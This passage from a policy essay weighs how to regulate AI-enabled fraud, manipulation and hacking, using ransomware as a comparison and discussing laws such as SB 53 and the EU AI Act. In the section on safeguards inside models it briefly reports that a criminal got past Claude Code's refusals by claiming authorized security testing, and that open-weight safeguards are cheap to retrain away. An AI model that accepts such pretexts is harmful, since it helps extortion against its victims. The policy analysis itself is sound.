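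AI companies, platforms, universities and other governments now do more of this work in public. Each sees only part of an operation. OpenAI can read what an operator typed into ChatGPT, but not what the same person typed into another company's model, and it decides which cases to publish. Outsiders can check the posts and articles it describes, but not the ChatGPT accounts. Some European governments still run dedicated agencies. France's Viginum, founded in 2021, investigates online campaigns involving foreign actors and publishes technical reports on them, but it cannot order platforms to remove content.

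## Should rules bind misusers, AI developers or intermediaries?

The history of ransomware suggests that laws against AI misuse will achieve little unless investigators can trace offenders and technical countermeasures make misuse harder or less profitable. Punishment deters people only if they expect the police to find them, and many people who misuse AI are as hard to find as ransomware gangs.

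People who accept this argument can still disagree about whether new rules should bind the people who misuse AI, the companies that develop it, or intermediaries such as banks and phone companies.

### Weak points in the argument

Nagin's review of deterrence research supports the first premise, since it found that the chance of arrest matters much more than the length of the sentence. The best objection is that a prohibition has uses besides deterrence. Some people learn from it that an act is a crime. The search ads that warned British booter customers seem to have worked partly by informing them, though only for a time. A prohibition also allows police to search computers and seize money, and gives banks and exchanges a reason to refuse the proceeds. But search powers are of little use when investigators don't know whose computer to search, so this objection partly supports the argument's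 conclusion.

The second premise is easier to dispute. AI lets people without technical skill clone a voice or write malicious software, and amateurs make mistakes. Investigators took only 17 days to trace the fake Biden calls to Steve Kramer. Someone who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate may be even easier to find, because the victim can often guess who did it.

The law can also reach some of the websites that amateurs use. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that Mr. Deepfakes, a site for fake sexual images, closed after press coverage and the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against publishing such images. But Rescorla cites research suggesting that the activity moved to other sites and did not decrease overall.

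Nobody has measured what share of AI misuse comes from amateurs. Catching them may also reduce harm by less than it reduces the number of misusers. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 fraudsters are domestic amateurs and the other 100 are professionals abroad who cause 80% of the losses. If fear of arrest makes half the amateurs stop and has no effect on the professionals, the number of fraudsters falls by 45% but losses fall by only 10%.

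A third objection is that the law has only partly failed against ransomware. Fewer victims pay, several large gangs have collapsed, and nobody knows how much more ransomware there would be if it were legal. This is a good reply to the claim that laws against ransomware have failed, but a weaker one to the claim that more tracing would make them work better.

Another problem with the argument is that tracing and countermeasures help the law in different ways. Tracing makes a prohibition more effective by raising the chance of punishment. Countermeasures such as offline backups would protect a hospital just as well if ransomware were legal, but they can also make punishment a stronger deterrent by shrinking the attacker's profit. In the invented ransomware example, doubling the penalty cuts the expected profit per attempt from $4,000 to $3,000. If better defences had already reduced the share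 of victims who pay from 25% to 16%, the expected profit would be only $400, and doubling the penalty would turn it into a $600 loss.

### How similar are the three problems?

The argument fits AI-enabled fraud better than it fits manipulation.

| | Ransomware | AI-enabled fraud | AI-enabled manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm visible? | Yes, though many victims don't tell the police | Usually, but sometimes only after months | Often not, because people who believe a false story don't know they are victims |
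| Is there a payment to trace? | Yes, if the victim pays, usually in cryptocurrency | Yes, through banks or cryptocurrency | Sometimes, from a sponsor to a contractor |
| Which lawful businesses can help stop it? | Exchanges, insurers, negotiators and hosting companies | Banks, exchanges, phone companies, platforms and AI providers | Platforms, phone companies, AI providers and news outlets |
| Are the offenders abroad? | Many are, often in Russia, but some live in countries that prosecute | Many are, including in Southeast Asian compounds | Some work for foreign governments, while others are domestic politicians or consultants |
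| Is the conduct clearly illegal? | Yes | Yes | Often not, unless the method or a hidden foreign sponsor makes it so |

The last row matters most for legislators. Better tracing would make existing fraud laws easier to enforce, but it cannot make a lawful article illegal. To punish more manipulation, a government would have to forbid more speech and trust officials to decide which political statements are false.

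The same difference affects AI companies. Rescorla points out that false political content is objectionable because someone presents it as true, and the request that produced it often does not reveal that intention. A model can recognize a request to write ransomware more easily than a request for a news script that the user intends to pass off as genuine.

### Regulating uses

One group would punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate how models are developed. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer. Attacking someone with a hammer is a crime, but lawmakers don't write separate rules for making hammers.

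Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, made a similar case in 2023 while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he noted that governments ban malware and strengthen computer networks, but don't regulate the programming language C just because people can write malware in it.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, has given the fullest version of the argument. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) says that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a pen or a computer. Howard argues that a government that wanted such a guarantee would have to stop people from using models directly and allow them only a narrow, controlled service. In a 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), Howard added that if the law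 made developers liable for misuse, only large companies with expensive lawyers could afford to build models.

Encryption is the best example from the history of ransomware for judging rules on developers. Ransomware depends on it, but so do online banking and shopping. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring a back door for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions. Keeping them would have made honest people's data less secure and would probably not have stopped a gang in Russia from writing its own encryption program.

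But the rest of the ransomware record weakens the case for relying on prohibitions alone. Britain has had a law against damaging other people's data since 1990, and gangs still attack British companies. Mensch's version of the argument is stronger than the hammer comparison because it also calls for better defences.

"Regulating uses" can also mean setting rules for lawful organizations that use AI in risky settings. Howard suggests healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Such rules might prevent a hospital from relying on a bad diagnostic tool, but a fraudster would ignore them. They could also affect far more organizations than rules for developers would. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, the policy writer Dean Ball warns that regulating by use may sound more market-friendly but often gives regulators much broader reach.

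### Regulating developers

The best reason to regulate developers is that AI can reduce attackers' costs faster than defenders can reduce their income. In the invented ransomware example, halving the share of victims who pay turns the attacker's $4,000 profit per attempt into a $1,000 loss. If AI also halves the cost of an attempt, from $5,000 to $2,500, that loss becomes a $1,500 profit. To eliminate that profit, defenders would have to cut the share of victims who pay from 12.5% to 8.75%. A developer that kept its model from helping with attacks could keep costs high for every attacker who relied on it.

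Supporters of this approach disagree about what to regulate. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would regulate the largest AI developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. They argue that when risky products change quickly, regulating the company works better than regulating particular models or uses, though they don't want this to be the only kind of AI regulation.

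A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to approving models based on tests before release, because regulators would have to foresee every harmful task, every setting in which the model might work and every tool it might use, including tools that don't exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would place duties along the whole supply chain, with separate tasks for developers, investors, independent evaluators and governments. They would let a developer publish an advanced model's weights only if it had credible evidence that the risks were manageable. They place little trust in licence terms, because Chinese military projects allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence forbade it.

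Ransomware offers limited evidence on these proposals. AI developers are more like makers of ordinary business software than people who write ransomware, who are criminals. Cl0p extorted hundreds or thousands of organizations at a time by exploiting a single flaw in one company's file-transfer software. A more careful developer could have protected all of them, which suggests that duties on makers of widely used software could prevent a lot of harm. But such a flaw helps only attackers, while most of the skills that make an AI model useful to criminals are also useful to everyone else.

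### Safeguards inside models

Developers can make their models less useful to criminals mainly by training them to refuse harmful requests, restricting who may use them, or removing dangerous material from their training data.

Refusals make misuse harder, but a determined user can often get around them. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion told it that the work was authorized security testing. Rescorla considers such safeguards modestly effective for models that run on the developer's computers, where the developer can keep improving the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards costs little, and that users sometimes weaken them by accident when they adapt a model.

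Restricted access works until a comparable model becomes freely available. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a few months at most. Even that is enough time to repair some of the flaws a new model can find. Anthropic's Project Glasswing depends on such a gap. It gave selected organizations early access to a model with strong hacking skills so they could secure their software. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need help.

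The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried the third method with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing the weights, which have been public since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot then measured how often different models could exploit real software flaws. The results below are from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

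| Model | Flaws it could exploit |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If a ransomware attacker's chance of success fell in the same proportion as the model's success rate, the expected profit in the invented example would drop from $4,000 to about $2,950, roughly the effect of doubling the penalty. This is a useful result for a safeguard that does not require catching anyone. But the attacker could recover about half of the loss by switching to DeepSeek's model.

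The released model was also far better at exploiting flaws than the one it replaced. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the new model's general improvement to much more training across hundreds of subjects, including many kinds of programming. Exploiting a flaw requires many of the same skills as fixing one, so a developer probably can't remove one ability without damaging the other. Removing training material should still be harder to undo than a refusal, because the user has to teach the model something new instead of persuading it to answer.

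Safeguards inside models will probably help least against fraud and manipulation. A text message asking a parent for money is harmless if their child really sent it. No existing training material would teach a model to write such messages for families but not for criminals.

### What the laws on frontier models cover

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models. These laws cover only a small part of the misuse described above.

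California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The $25.6 million fraud against Arup falls far below that threshold. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost enough to exceed it, but a similar attack would count only if an AI model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

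The EU's AI Act goes further. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary code of practice lists cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks to consider. Developers must also report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that these reports can reveal dangers regulators would otherwise miss, but that their usefulness depends on what counts as "serious". The Act's definition includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. One fraud against a pensioner would probably not qualify, even if a million similar frauds would together do more damage than one large cyberattack.

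None of the three laws requires a developer to compensate a fraud victim or to help police find the person who misused its model. For ordinary fraud and extortion, governments still depend on criminal law and on the duties of intermediaries.

### Binding intermediaries

The case for binding intermediaries starts from the economic idea that, if several people could prevent a harm, the law should give the job to the *least-cost avoider*, the one who can do it most cheaply. The legal scholar Kristian Stout argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that this may often be the company that gives customers access to an AI model. That company can see new accounts, payment details, attempts to hide a connection and suspicious patterns of questions long before a regulator can. Stout opposes bans on open-weight models and wants policymakers to "police the APIs", the connections through which customers'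 software reaches a company's model.

A company that sells access to an AI model may not have developed it. Anthropic both develops Claude and sells access to it, but any hosting company can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and sell access to that. The host could monitor its customers, which Moonshot cannot do, but a law that bound only developers would not cover the host.

Stout's own evidence shows that monitoring can work but has limits. Anthropic discovered that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. By then, each account had collected more than 650 exchanges on average. A fraudster who needs only a few hundred convincing messages would be much harder to notice.

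Evidence from ransomware and fraud most strongly supports rules that bind intermediaries, at least where money changes hands. Cryptocurrency exchanges, British banks and Lingo Telecom had more to lose by ignoring the authorities than the criminals or Kramer did.

The least-cost avoider also differs from case to case. An AI provider is well placed to stop someone who asks it for hundreds of phishing emails, but a bank is more likely to notice that 20 strangers have sent money to the same new account. For a fake video call like the one at Arup, the least-cost avoider may be the employee, who could phone the boss. A general duty on every intermediary would therefore waste money and inconvenience many honest customers. Binding intermediaries also works less well against manipulation, because a platform that must remove suspicious political posts is likely to remove lawful ones too.

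### Putting resilience first

The last group would put most effort into *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that restricting access to dangerous models can be the main protection.

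In an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. They require strong justification for government measures that take effect before any harm has occurred, burden people not directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They don't reject every restriction. For example, they think voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

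Narayanan and Kapoor draw their main evidence from cybersecurity. Software companies responded to the first internet worms by paying people who reported flaws, testing programs automatically and distributing fixes faster. Automated tools were soon able to find flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download these tools for free, defenders gained from them because they knew their own systems best. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition was painful and that teenagers could at one point knock major websites offline.

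Ransomware complicates this history because it grew into a billion-dollar business while these defences were improving. It still provides some of the best evidence for resilience, since good backups let victims refuse to pay, although they don't prevent weeks of disruption.

Backups cannot restore lost savings or undo a lost election, so fraud and manipulation need other kinds of resilience. Payment delays and call-backs can help against fraud. For false political content, Rescorla recommends that publishers and governments attach signed provenance records to their genuine material so people can verify it. Few cameras and almost no web browsers support such records yet, so viewers can infer very little from a missing record.

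*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents resilience as a complement to limits on what AI can do, but the two approaches compete for money and political attention. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that politicians prefer restrictions because a president can impose them quickly and AI companies bear most of the cost, whereas resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and someone to pay for it. For example, a school with one part-time technician needs more than an expert's recommendation to secure its network.
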